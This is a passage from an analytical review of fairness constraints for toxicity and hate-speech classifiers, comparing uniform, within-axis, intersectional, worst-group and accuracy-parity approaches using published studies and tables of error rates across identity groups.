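Kearns and colleagues deal with scarce data by giving small groups less weight. Their measure multiplies a group's difference from the overall rate by the group's share of the population. Suppose a classifier flags 10% of all comments. A group with 1% of the comments and a flagging rate of 60% scores 0.5 percentage points (50 × 0.01), while a group with 30% of the comments and a rate of 12% scores 0.6 (2 × 0.3). The second group scores as worse off, although the classifier flags the first group's comments at six times the overall rate.

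Gohar and Cheng object that such weighting neglects the minorities that intersectional fairness is supposed to protect, and so repeats the gerrymandering. They point out that differential fairness and "max-min" fairness, which is based on the worst-treated combination, leave nobody out but need data on every combination. They see promise in measures like Molina and Loiseau's, which tolerate a known fraction of exceptions, though the exceptions could still be concentrated in the same small group. Gohar and Cheng also found little evidence of how well the intersectional definitions work on real data, especially for the groups they fail to protect.

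Constraints on single groups may also reduce some of the bias against combinations of identities. The uniform constraint did so in the tweet experiment by Subramanian and colleagues, which included combinations in its average gap in recall.

### Intersectional gaps in recent systems

The closest recent evidence on toxicity detection is *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers combined twelve datasets of stereotypes, hate speech and other biased text into a collection of 46,781 English texts, and tested whether language models could tell which of nine identity axes a text targeted. About 12% of the biased texts targeted more than one axis. The next table gives differences in FNR, in percentage points. The last two columns compare texts that target two axes with texts that target only one of them, and show the larger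 of the two differences.

| Model | Largest gap between single axes | Gender and sexual orientation | Gender and race |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 19.2 | 43.6 | 37.3 |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL, fine-tuned | 20.8 | 27.8 | 30.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, ten examples in prompt | 19.9 | 28.8 | 9.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ten examples in prompt | 27.4 | 16.4 | 8.8 |

The fine-tuned models look fairly even across single axes but have much larger gaps on texts that target two, which Majumdar and colleagues describe as gerrymandering. Llama-3.1-70B, however, had smaller gaps for the two combinations than between single axes when its prompt included examples. Without examples, its gap for gender and sexual orientation was 73.6 points. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may overstate the problem in newer ones.

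A model also has two chances to make a mistake on a text that targets two axes. If it has to name both axes to be correct, and misses each independently 20% of the time, it will get 36% of such texts wrong even if it has no special weakness on combinations. The comparison is also between axes, not between groups such as black women and white women. The comparison is better evidence that some detectors struggle with complex targets than that they treat particular combinations of people unfairly.

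Similar doubts apply to much of the research on intersectional bias. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, give the example of a language model that rates a woman 3 points higher than a man on anxiety, and a Muslim 4 points higher than a Hindu on depression. If the two effects simply add up, the model's ratings of a Muslim woman are 5 points away from those of a Hindu man (√(3² + 4²)), which is farther than either effect alone. Many audits would report this as intersectional bias because they only test whether a combination fares worse than each of its parts.

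To test that criterion, they built 150 artificial datasets in which identities had separate effects but no combination had an effect of its own. Each dataset had 738 pairs of identity values, such as poor and transgender. The usual criterion wrongly classified an average of 66 pairs per dataset as intersectional. Comparing each pair with the sum of its identities' separate effects reduced that average to 0.09.

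They then asked 13 open language models to fill in personality and mental-health questionnaires about 10,000 invented Indian people. On average, the usual criterion flagged 7.1% of the pairs and the additive method 3.0%, and only about nine pairs per model appeared on both lists. The combination of gender identity and sexual orientation stood out in every model. But the effects were small in absolute terms. A typical model scored a queer transgender person's anxiety 0.28 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 21, than the separate effects of the two labels would predict. Only about half of the flagged pairs were flagged again in a fresh sample of invented people.

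The choice of constraint depends on whether the effects of different identities add up or interact. If the effects of race and gender add up, reducing the gaps on each axis also reduces the gap for black women. If the axes are also independent and every group is within 3 points of the overall FPR, a combination of two groups is at most 6 points away from it, and a combination of three at most 9. Constraints on single groups cannot remove an interaction like the one in the example of black men and white women, where the separate effects are zero. Rahul and colleagues' results suggest that many reported intersectional gaps are additive, which means single-axis constraints can address them. However, they measured the traits that models attribute to people, not error rates or harm.

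*HInter* (2025) tested 18 language models by replacing identity words in a text and checking whether the model's answer changed. Of the test inputs, 14.6% exposed intersectional bias, but tests that change one identity at a time missed only 16.6% of those cases, or about 2.4% of all inputs. Rahul and colleagues report that *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, by Kanubala and Valera, likewise showed that intersectional fairness metrics for classifiers respond more to additive bias than to interactions.

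*Compounding Disadvantage* (2026), an audit of the explanations that language models write for Indian and American students, concludes that measuring one attribute at a time substantially underestimates disparities. Income had the largest effect on its own, while disability mattered more when combined with other disadvantages. But Rahul and colleagues list this audit among those that use the weaker criterion, so some of the extra disparity may come from separate effects adding up. Students with several disadvantages would still be worst off, so a developer who wants to protect them has a reason to measure combinations even if the attributes don't interact.

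Single-axis figures can also hide a disparity by averaging across subgroups. *Intersectional Divergence* (2025) reports that a model trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, seemed to have only a small racial bias overall but a much larger one within each sex. The direction of bias can depend on which identities are combined. In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), a test of six models on multiple-choice questions, models were more accurate when the correct answer matched a stereotype about race and social class. For race and gender, five of the six were more accurate when the correct answer contradicted the stereotype.

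An analysis may find no interaction between two identities only because the combination is too rare in the dataset. In the main analysis by Rahul and colleagues, no pair involving caste interacted in more than 4 of the 13 models, and 47 pairs of caste and social class had too few people to test. When they changed only the caste and class labels in individual descriptions, from Brahmin to Dalit and from rich to poor working class, they found an interaction in 12 of the 13 models. It was about as large as the one between gender identity and sexual orientation.

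## The case against equal error rates as the target

Uniform, within-axis and intersectional constraints compare different groups, but all aim for equal error rates. Some researchers think this is the wrong aim. They argue that a developer can reach parity by making a classifier worse for the groups it worked best for, that error rates can differ even when the classifier treats equally risky comments alike, and that parity can conflict with scores that mean the same thing for every group. If they are right, the choice of reference rate is secondary.

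### Levelling down

A parity constraint limits the difference between groups' error rates but not the rates themselves. If a classifier misses 30% of the toxic comments about women and 50% of those about Muslims, it can satisfy the constraint by missing 50% of both. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. It closes the gap by making the classifier worse for one group without improving it for the other.

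Their main example is a hypothetical system that predicts lung cancer and has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients. The developer first moves the Black patients with the least certain low-risk ratings to high risk. This catches more cancers but also causes more unnecessary scans, so the developer has to stop at some point, before the gap is fully closed. The developer could close the rest of the gap by moving some white patients from high risk to low risk, but the system would then miss more of their cancers and no Black patient would benefit.

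Standard methods tend to level down because they look for the most accurate classifier that satisfies the constraint. Changing a verdict reduces accuracy least when the classifier was unsure of it, and every group has such borderline cases. Moving both groups towards the middle therefore loses less accuracy than lifting the worse-served group all the way. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, and each time one group gained while the other lost. Reporting only the size of the gap, as FPED and FNED do, hides that loss. The fall in the score for nationality in Gencoglu's Gab experiment may be a case of levelling down.

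*Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) compares a model whose recall is 50% for the worst-served group and 60% for the best-served with one whose recall is 65% and 95%. The second model is better for both groups, but the first is fairer according to differential fairness, which measures only the ratio between them. This problem is harder to notice when there are many combinations of identities, because few people belong to either the best- or the worst-served group, so harm to those groups barely affects overall accuracy.

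One study tested four fairness methods on about 32,000 English tweets labelled for hate speech and for age, race, gender and country. Without any fairness method, recall (the share of hate speech caught) was 77% for the worst-served combination of identities and 96% for the best-served. A method that removes information about identity from the text representation lowered these figures to 38% and 73%. Fair MixUp, which trains on blends of examples from different groups, raised them to 84% and 98%. Fairness methods can therefore level down, making recall worse for every group, but they don't always do so. However, Fair MixUp also lowered balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless tweets left unflagged, from 79% to 76%. Since recall rose, the method probably flagged more harmless tweets as hate speech.

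Levelling down has some defences. A strict egalitarian values equality even when it benefits nobody, though most egalitarians also care how well off people are. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept levelling down where removing an entrenched advantage can open up access to something scarce. They also accept it as a form of protest, as when Benton County, Oregon, suspended all marriage licences until the courts settled whether same-sex couples could marry. Neither of these last two defences fits a toxicity filter well, because catching abuse of Christians does not usually stop the filter from catching abuse of Muslims. The exception is a site where human moderators check every flag, since their time is scarce.

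Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints instead. The developer sets a minimum acceptable level for every group, such as 70% recall, and improves performance for the groups below it without reducing it for the others. This needs no reference rate, which removes half of the disagreement between the uniform and within-axis views. But the developer still has to decide whether the minimum should be the same for race as for gender. If toxic comments about race are harder to recognise, a single minimum will be either very hard to meet for race or easy to meet for gender.

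### How risk is spread within a group

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that an accurate model should be expected to have unequal error rates when the distribution of risk differs between groups. For example, a hypothetical classifier that assigns each comment its true chance of being toxic and flags everything above 50% could still have different error rates for such groups.

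| Group | Comments | Chance of being toxic | Verdict | Toxic | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 10% | Pass | 80 | 720 |
| A | 200 | 60% | Flag | 120 | 80 |
| B | 800 | 2.5% | Pass | 20 | 780 |
| B | 200 | 90% | Flag | 180 | 20 |

Both groups have a base rate of 20%, and the classifier flags 20% of the comments about each. The false positive rate (FPR) is 10% for group A and 2.5% for group B, and the false negative rate (FNR) is 40% for A and 10% for B. The classifier applied the same standard to every comment, and the error rates differ because group A has more ambiguous comments.

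Raising the FPR for group B to 10% would require flagging about 62 comments that each have a 2.5% chance of being toxic, while comments about group A with a 10% chance still pass. Lowering the FPR for group A to 2.5% would require passing 150 of its 200 riskiest comments, which would raise its FNR to 85%. Corbett-Davies and Goel would keep the verdicts unchanged, because they think fairness usually requires a developer to estimate risk as accurately as possible and then apply the same threshold to everyone.

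The FPR also depends on which comments are in the pool. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) points out that police could lower the FPR of a tool that predicts reoffending by arresting more innocent people whom the tool rates as low-risk. Likewise, adding 800 obviously harmless comments about group A would halve that group's FPR, from 10% to 5%, without changing how any existing comment is classified.

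Comparing groups only within an axis reduces this problem when those groups have similar distributions of risk. That seems plausible for men and women, since the model Surana trained separated toxic from harmless comments about equally well for both. This comparison does not help when groups on the same axis differ, as Christians and Muslims do in their base rates.

The best reply is that a risk estimate depends on what the classifier can recognise. It may give a comment about group A a 60% chance of being toxic only because it cannot tell quotation from abuse. A better model might separate those 200 comments into clearly toxic and clearly harmless ones, so the unequal error rates would be a sign that the classifier serves group A worse, even though it uses the same threshold for every group. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept a version of this point. A bank that judges applicants only by neighbourhood,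 ignoring income and credit history, can turn away creditworthy minority applicants even though its risk scores are right on average.

The labels may also be wrong. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that arrest records overstate crime among groups that the police arrest more readily. Toxicity labels are opinions, and *Fairly Accurate* (Kovatchev, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier finding that annotators were less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive when they knew the author's likely dialect or race. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) shows, in a model of lending, that parity rules help a disadvantaged group in more cases when the lender systematically underestimates that group's scores. Still, a developer who calculates error rates from biased labels will equalise the wrong quantities, so label bias is a problem for both supporters and critics of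 equal error rates.

Foulds and colleagues object on moral grounds that a fairness definition should correct differences caused by oppression, not build them into the system. They are concerned with people's chances of success, and they assume that potential is similar across groups. Their argument applies only indirectly to comments. Comments about Muslims have a high base rate of abuse because of how other people write about Muslims, but extra false alarms affect people who discuss Muslims without abuse.

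Some gaps may also be due to chance. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that comparing a measured gap with a fixed limit raises false alarms for small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. Ferrara's remedy is a statistical test that accounts for group size. The Jigsaw experiments use a fixed limit, a tolerance of 3 percentage points for every group.

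### Calibrated scores

A toxicity score is calibrated if it matches the actual frequency of toxic comments, so that about 70% of the comments scored at 70% are toxic. Moderators need this to hold within every group, or the same score will mean different things depending on whom a comment mentions. When toxicity is more common in comments about some groups than others, a single threshold on calibrated scores usually produces unequal error rates, for much the same reason that equal error rates conflict with equal precision. A developer can equalise the error rates by using a different threshold for each group, but then two comments that are equally likely to be toxic can get different verdicts.

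However, calibration alone is a weak guarantee. A classifier could score every comment about Christians at 9.1% and every comment about Muslims at 22.8%, their base rates in the Jigsaw data, and be perfectly calibrated for both groups. With a threshold of 20%, it would flag every comment about Muslims and none about Christians.

Real classifiers may not be calibrated for each group. Surana measured calibration error for standard training and for the same study's two bias-reduction methods, reweighting for small groups and worst-group training. To do this, Surana sorted 20,000 test comments into 15 bands by score and averaged the difference between the scores and the actual frequency of toxicity. The first row of the table shows the calibration error, in percentage points, for comments that mention no identity. The other rows show how much higher or lower the error was for each group.

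| Comments | Standard | Reweighted | Worst-group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identity | 1.0 | 2.5 | 11.8 |
| White | +7.7 | +23.2 | +1.7 |
| Black | +8.5 | +23.0 | +2.7 |
| Muslim | +6.1 | +9.2 | −1.4 |
| Christian | +3.2 | +4.9 | −0.8 |
| Jewish | +13.4 | +16.0 | +1.1 |
| Female | +2.9 | +6.9 | +0.7 |
| Male | +3.3 | +8.5 | +1.0 |
| Gay or lesbian | +8.7 | +15.3 | −0.4 |

Under standard training, calibration was worse for all eight groups than for comments that mention no identity. If that is right, a single threshold does not yet hold every group to the same standard of risk. But the measure exaggerates the gaps for small groups, because it averages absolute differences, which chance makes larger when each band holds few comments. The largest gap is for comments about Jews, the smallest group, with 83 comments. Surana's confidence intervals do not remove this effect, because they come from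 resampling the same comments. The gaps of 23 points for race under reweighted training are too large for chance to explain.

Worst-group training nearly eliminated the calibration gaps between groups, but only because calibration became bad for every group. Replacing equal error rates with equal calibration therefore does not avoid levelling down.

### Minimising the worst group's error

A developer can also drop parity and make the worst group's result as good as possible:

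minimise over θ: max(loss_1(θ), …, loss_N(θ)).

Making a better-served group worse cannot improve this maximum, so the objective never rewards levelling down. The algorithm that Surana used, Group DRO, works as follows:

1. Each group g has a weight q_g.
2. After each batch of comments, the program multiplies q_g by exp(η × loss_g), so groups with a high loss gain weight. The constant η, here 0.001, sets the speed.
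3. The program rescales the weights and updates the model to reduce the weighted loss.

With worst-group training, a harmless comment about white people scored as more toxic than a toxic comment that mentions no identity in 13% of pairs, down from 22%. But the opposite mistake, scoring a toxic comment about white people below a harmless comment that mentions no identity, rose from 5% to 14.5%. The method seems to have partly traded false alarms for misses.

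This was not a strong test of the idea, because comments that mention no identity still held 83% of the group weight. This is probably because such comments appear in almost every batch of 16, so their weight had far more chances to grow than the weight for comments about black people, which appear in roughly one batch in nine.

A worst-group objective needs no reference rate, but with several axes it behaves much like a uniform rule. In the earlier example with four groups, minimising the highest FPR would target only the racial groups until both had fallen to 10%, the rate for women. If comments about race are inherently harder to classify, that might never happen. A developer who takes the within-axis view could instead add up the worst result on each axis, but the original dispute would then return as one about how to group the losses. Either objective protects black women as a combination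 only if the developer includes them as a separate group.

### Separate thresholds and separate models

Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend a separate model for each group when the same evidence predicts different risks in different groups. For example, women are less likely to reoffend than men with similar criminal histories, so a model that ignores gender overstates women's risk. Wisconsin uses gender-specific tools for this reason. Unlike separate thresholds, which change only the decisions, separate models improve the risk scores themselves. A developer could combine separate models with one threshold, which would treat people with equal risk equally without aiming for equal error rates.

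Surana set a separate threshold for each group, choosing the value between 0.1 and 0.9 that brought the group's total error rate closest to the rate for comments mentioning no identity. This did little to close the gaps on the test comments. The gap for white people fell from 19.9 percentage points to 19.7, and the gaps for Christians and men also shrank slightly. But the gap grew from 9.3 points to 11.2 for Muslims and from 3.6 to 4.7 for women.

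Delaney and colleagues had more success on Jigsaw comments, where separate thresholds roughly halved the gap in recall between religious groups. Much of the reason is probably that they targeted recall instead of total error. Recall is easy to adjust because lowering a threshold never reduces it, but how far any threshold can reduce total error depends on how well the scores separate toxic from harmless comments.

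Some harmless comments also score too high for a different threshold to correct the error. Reweighted training gave the harmless comment "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks" a score of 0.99, compared with 0.68 under standard training. Standard training gave no harmless comment about white, Muslim or gay people a score above 0.99, but the other two methods each gave such scores to between 1.5% and 4.3% of them.

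The same problem limits abstention, in which the classifier leaves its lowest-confidence comments to a human moderator. With standard training, abstaining on the 30% of comments with the lowest confidence cut the overall error rate from 5.35% to 0.75%. The excess error for women almost disappeared, but the excess for white people was still 11.4 points. After worst-group training, abstention made the remaining classifications less accurate, because the model's confidence no longer indicated whether it was right.

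Separate thresholds and models for several identity axes also need a rule for comments that belong to more than one group. Surana assigned each comment to the first identity it mentioned. A developer could instead apply the strictest threshold, or train a model for every combination of identities, though many combinations would have too few comments to train on. These methods can avoid a common reference rate, but the standard applied to a comment then depends on how the groups are chosen.

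### Equal accuracy

Accuracy parity requires the same share of correct verdicts for every group, but allows their false positive and false negative rates to differ. Kovatchev and colleagues applied it to 24,783 tweets that a program had sorted by dialect. After ordinary training, the language model BERT was 88.1% accurate on tweets in African American English and 94.3% accurate on the rest. Training for equal accuracy brought both figures to 91.5%, which improved accuracy for the first group and reduced it for the second.

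The false positive rate (FPR) for African American English also fell, from 13.3% to 8.8%, while the FPR for other tweets rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. But the dataset contains only 302 harmless tweets in African American English, and about 60 of them would have been in the test set, so the improvement amounts to roughly three fewer false positives.

In *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion*, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) apply the idea to a different task, detecting which groups a post is about, whether or not it is toxic. They argue that mistaking a post about Latinx people for one about Black people is as bad as the reverse, so both kinds of error should count equally. They reject equalized odds because it can leave rarely targeted groups with lower accuracy. In their invented example, half of posts target group A and a tenth target group B. If both groups have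 a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 20%, accuracy is 75% for A and 71% for B.

The reason is that a group's total error is

error_g = FPR + p_g × (FNR − FPR),

where p_g is the base rate. If two groups have the same FPR and FNR, their accuracy differs by the gap in base rates times the gap between FNR and FPR. Gupta and colleagues conclude that equalized odds and accuracy parity are compatible only if base rates are equal or the classifier guesses at random. The second condition is a mistake. The formula requires only that FPR and FNR be equal to each other, and a classifier with 10% for both is 90% accurate for every group, whatever the base rates.

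Their experiments also use balanced accuracy, the average of recall and 1 − FPR, which is automatically equal across groups when both error rates are. The theorem therefore does not apply to what they measured. They compared their own method, which penalises differences in error between every pair of groups, with ordinary training and with a method they describe as balancing the FNR between groups. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

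| Data | Training | Best-served group | Worst-served group | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech, 7 racial groups | Ordinary | 86.9 | 65.0 | 21.9 | 77.3 |
| | Balanced FNR | 85.3 | 73.9 | 11.4 | 80.5 |
| | Equal accuracy | 83.9 | 78.3 | 5.5 | 82.0 |
| HateXplain, 5 racial groups | Ordinary | 81.8 | 70.8 | 11.0 | 74.7 |
| | Balanced FNR | 79.2 | 71.9 | 7.3 | 74.8 |
| | Equal accuracy | 77.5 | 72.3 | 5.2 | 74.7 |

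On the first dataset, the worst-served group gained 13 points under the equal-accuracy method and the best-served group lost 3, a trade many people would accept. On the second, the worst-served group gained 1.5 points and the best-served lost 4.3, so most of the narrowing came from the best-served group's loss. Gupta and colleagues warn that equalized odds can degrade some groups, but their own method harmed the best-served groups more than balancing the false negative rate did. Accuracy parity is still a form of parity, so it remains open to the levelling-down objection.

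All of these groups are racial, so the experiments do not test several axes. Applied to the seven Jigsaw groups, the method would compare 21 pairs, of which only five lie within an axis (one for gender, one for race and three for religion). Including the other 16 would mean choosing a uniform constraint over a within-axis one, and that choice would matter at least as much here. The three-axis model that Cheng and colleagues trained has an FPR of roughly 5% and an FNR of roughly 47%. At those rates, the total error would be about 18% for a group with a base rate of 30% and about 11% for a group with a base rate of 14%. Equal accuracy between race and gender would then require lower error rates for race than for gender, although race seems to be harder to classify.

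## Whether bias and language differ from one identity to another

The within-axis rule makes sense if groups on the same axis are more alike than groups on different axes, either in the language people use to attack them or in the mistakes classifiers make about them. Cheng and colleagues did not test this. The evidence on language is fairly favourable to the rule, at least for older classifiers, but the evidence on mistakes is much less favourable.

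### Training on one target and testing on another

Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, tested whether a classifier trained to detect hate speech against one group can detect it against another. They built a collection of posts for each of ten targets: women, men, LGBTQ+ people, Black people, white people, Asian people, Latinx people, Jews, Christians, and Muslims and Arabs combined. Every collection drew equal amounts of hate speech from the same four datasets, one of which was Civil Comments. Otherwise, poor performance on a new target might have been due to moving from news comments to Twitter rather than to the change of target. They also fixed the share of hate speech at 30% in every collection, so differences in base rates, which are large in the Jigsaw data, cannot explain the results.

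They trained DistilBERT on one collection at a time, tested it on the others, and averaged the results of five training runs. F1 for hate speech often dropped from over 70 to under 40 when the training and test targets differed. A classifier that flagged every post would do better, scoring 46. A classifier scoring under 40 must have missed more than 40% of the hate speech, unless its flags were less accurate than random guesses.

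Yoder and colleagues then grouped targets with similar patterns of results, without using information about which axis each target belonged to. The targets formed three clusters, matching religion, race or ethnicity, and gender or sexuality. When they pooled the posts by category and repeated the test, F1 fell by almost half in some cases. Classifiers trained on race or religion did especially badly on gender and sexuality, while those trained on race did somewhat better on religion, and vice versa. This is the best available support for using axes as the unit of comparison, but it does not show whether gender and sexual orientation should be one axis or two, because the study merged them.

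A group's social power mattered less. Classifiers trained on hate against marginalised groups still worked fairly well on hate against white people, men and Christians. Removing hate against these dominant groups from the training data improved performance on two of seven datasets, but so did removing similarly frequent hate against other groups. These results also favour the within-axis rule, because comparing black people with white people, or women with men, would be a poor choice if hate against dominant groups were a different kind of language.

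However, the drop in F1 probably overstates how different the language is. In the collection about women, all the hate speech targeted women, while the harmless posts could concern women or no group. A classifier could do well on that collection by treating words for women as a sign of hate, but this would not help it with posts about Muslims. The words most typical of each collection were mostly names and slurs for its target group.

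Vocabulary also differs within an axis. Typical words included "terrorist" and "bomb" in hate against Muslims and Arabs, "gas" and "oven" in hate against Jews, and "priest" in hate against Christians. If different vocabulary is a reason not to compare Muslims with women, it is also a reason not to compare Muslims with Jews. Differences in language also need not produce differences in error rates, because a classifier trained on all ten targets could learn the vocabulary for each and make mistakes equally often on all of them.

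A newer experiment found that training on one target carries over to others much more. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eight language models write texts about 34 groups in the voices of invented characters. They then trained DeBERTa-v3, a somewhat larger model than DistilBERT, which dates from 2019, on 2,000 of these texts. When all 2,000 were about a single group, average F1 was about 70 on four outside test sets that were not limited to that group. Spreading the same number of texts over all 34 groups raised average F1 by only 0.4 points according to the paper's text, or 1.8 according to its results table.

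In these training texts, both the hateful and the harmless examples are about the group, so a classifier cannot tell them apart by the group's name. That may be why so much more of what it learned carried over to other groups than in the 2022 experiment. The scores from the two studies are not directly comparable, because the test sets contain different shares of hate speech and most of the newer test sets are not split by target. Still, the result suggests that a modern classifier learns a good deal about hate speech in general from examples about one group.

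Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. They trained a very small language model separately on about 2,000 texts for each of 12 groups on which it had performed badly. Average F1 reached 55.6. Training on all 34 groups together raised it to 79.9 and improved the score for each of the 12. For Christians, the separate training raised F1 only from 33.7 to 37.7, while the joint training raised it to 86.5. But the joint training used more than 30 times as much data, which alone could account for much of the difference.

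### Changing only the group in a sentence

The studies above mix differences in wording with differences in how a classifier treats the groups. The September 2026 test by Wang and Song separates the two. Its sentences came from HateCheck, a test suite for hate speech classifiers that has 421 templates in identical form for all seven groups, 325 of them hateful.

| Model | Hateful templates on which the verdict depended on the group | Extra misses for women, in points |
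|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 10.5% | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 6.2% | 4.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2.2% | 1.6 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.9% | 0.6 |

Since the wording is identical, language cannot explain these differences, so some classifiers treat identities differently. But the differences do not follow identity axes such as gender. The miss rate was clearly higher for women in three models and for immigrants in one (Hy4 Preview, by 2.9 points). No other group stood out in any model. Trans people would share a gender axis with women, but their miss rates were closer to those of Muslims and Black people.

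Other differences come from language, such as the reclaimed slurs mentioned earlier. They account for most of the 132 HateCheck templates that exist for only some of the groups. On the full suite, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs. On the shared templates, the excess for Black people was only 3.6 percentage points.

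Reclaimed slurs support the argument of Cheng and colleagues, since some identities have them and others lack them. But they do not support their choice of comparison. White people have few slurs to reclaim, so comparing black people with white people would leave this difference in place. Gay people do have reclaimed slurs, and the models also tended to flag those, so for this problem it would be better to compare across axes, such as black people with gay people.

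### Error rates by group in moderation services

Results on real comments are similarly mixed. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues tested how well each moderation service separated toxic from harmless comments about eight groups. The table gives their Civil Comments results for the three most accurate services, as AUC in percent. Each score comes from a sample of half comments about the group and half random comments, so the scores understate the differences between groups.

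| Axis | Group | Comments | Amazon | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Asian | 284 | 92 | 80 | 91 |
| Race | Black | 4,230 | 86 | 73 | 87 |
| Race | Latinx | 130 | 95 | 87 | 98 |
| Religion | Jewish | 714 | 91 | 77 | 93 |
| Religion | Muslim | 3,978 | 89 | 74 | 89 |
| Gender | Female | 6,170 | 95 | 79 | 94 |
| Sexuality and gender identity | LGBTQIA+ | 2,674 | 85 | 72 | 86 |
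| Disability | Disabled | 1,048 | 96 | 83 | 95 |

In all three services, the score for Black people is much closer to the scores for Muslims and LGBTQIA+ people than to the score for Latinx people. With OpenAI's service, the scores for Black and Latinx people differ by 14 points, while the score for Black people is within 1 point of those for Muslims and LGBTQIA+ people. The score for Latinx people is based on only 130 comments, but Asian people also scored 4 to 7 points higher than Black people. A rule that compares racial groups only with one another would therefore compare groups that these services treat differently.

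The direction of bias can also differ between groups on the same identity axis. Hartmann and colleagues replaced the identity words in a sentence with words for a dominant group, such as terms for Latinx people with terms for white people, and compared the hate scores. Words for Latinx people mostly scored lower than words for white people, whereas words for Black people tended to score slightly higher. The score also depends on which word is used for a group. On a scale from 0 to 1, "gay" raised the hate score by 0.24 on average, while "LGBTQ+" raised it by 0.05.

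Hate speech detectors still have trouble with the word "gay". When Becker and colleagues retested detectors in 2026, results for most groups were similar to those of an earlier study, but nearly every detector did badly on texts about gay people. Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about them and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including one that began "Gay people are awesome".

Zhang and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, on 7,838 machine-written texts and found larger gaps between individual groups than between identity axes. Average F1 for each axis ranged from 78.3 for sexuality to 89.6 for religion, a gap of 11.3 points. F1 for individual groups ranged from 63.5 for straight people to 92.8 for Christians, a gap of 29.3 points. Some of this difference is expected because an average over several groups varies less than the groups themselves, and F1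 also depends on how many of the texts about a group are hateful. But the score for men was 10.4 points below the score for gender as a whole, nearly as much as the gap between the highest and lowest axes.

Their small language model showed the same pattern after training on all 34 groups. Its F1 was 79.6 for both Black people and women, but 67.1 for Asian people. The scores for Christians and Muslims were almost equal, at 86.5 and 86.6, although religion had by far the most remaining bias in the 2022 Jigsaw experiment. The size of the gap within an axis evidently depends on the data as well as the identities.

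Gaps between axes also depend heavily on how developers prepare a model. When Majumdar and colleagues gave two models with 8 to 9 billion parameters no examples in the prompt, the miss rates for the easiest and hardest axes differed by about 60 percentage points. Adding relevant examples reduced the gap for one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, to about 26 points, close to the roughly 20 points for the best fine-tuned models. This suggests that the language associated with each identity does not fully determine how hard it is to classify. Some of the difficulty does seem to persist, since bias about nationality and physical appearance remained harder to detect with every method they used.

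### Groups that fit more than one axis

A within-axis rule requires assigning every group to an axis, and for some groups the choice is nearly arbitrary. Among the datasets that Majumdar and colleagues combined, one labelled bias against Arabs as racial and another as religious. They counted Arabs under race, kept religion for explicit mentions of a faith, and counted Jews under both. They also put "Mexican" under nationality but "Hispanic" under race, though the same insult could use either word.

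Yoder and colleagues had to make the opposite choice about Arabs, grouping them with Muslims because hate speech often treated "Muslims and Arabs" as one target. The combined group fell into the religion cluster. They suggest that this blurring of race and religion, which also affects hate against Jews, may explain why classifiers transferred better between those two categories than from either to gender.

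The choice can decide whether a classifier passes. For example, the false positive rates (FPRs) calculated earlier from the Jigsaw base rates were 9.0% for Jews, 4.7% for Christians, 13.8% for Muslims, 21.4% for black people and 18.2% for white people.

| Where Jews are counted | Reference FPR for that axis | Distance for Jews | Distance for black people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.6% | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |
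| Race | 17.5% | 8.5 points | 3.9 points |

With a tolerance of 3 points, comments about Jews satisfy the rule if Jews count as a religious group, but violate it if they count as a racial one. Moving them also pulls down the reference rate for race, so comments about black people now violate the rule as well. The classifier has made exactly the same mistakes in both cases. (These figures ignore comments that mention several groups.)

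Counting Jews as both a racial and a religious group, as Majumdar and colleagues did, would be stricter still. The FPR for Jews would have to be within 3 points of both roughly 8% and roughly 17%. No value satisfies both conditions, so the developer would have to bring the rates for race and religion closer together, which the within-axis rule was meant to avoid.

### Clusters learned from data

A developer could instead use data to cluster the groups, and then compare groups only within each cluster. The clusters could be based on how well training on one group carries over to another, or on which combinations of error rates a classifier can reach for each group.

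The case for doing this is mixed so far. The clusters that Yoder and colleagues learned from data largely matched the conventional axes. Clusters based on classifier performance would look different, and for the moderation services they would probably put Black people, Muslims and LGBTQIA+ people together. Yoder and colleagues' clusters are closer to what Cheng and colleagues meant when they wrote about language. Performance-based clusters matter more for a constraint on error rates, because the performance lost by equalising two groups depends on how well the classifier can do on each.

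Clusters based on performance may also be unstable. Perspective's score for Latinx people was 11 points above its score for Black people on Civil Comments, but 3 points below it on ToxiGen, a set of largely machine-written texts with many veiled insults. For OpenAI's service, the gap between these groups shrank from 14 points to 1. Clusters formed on news comments might therefore not make sense on another website.

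A worse problem with using a classifier's own error rates to form the clusters is that groups with similar error rates would end up together, so the gaps within each cluster would be small almost by definition. In the tests by Wang and Song, women would form a cluster of their own for Hy4 Preview. There would then be no other group to compare them with, and a model that misses more hate against women than against any other group would pass. The clusters would have to be based on something other than the mistakes of the classifier under test, such as the wording of the comments or the errors of several unrelated classifiers.

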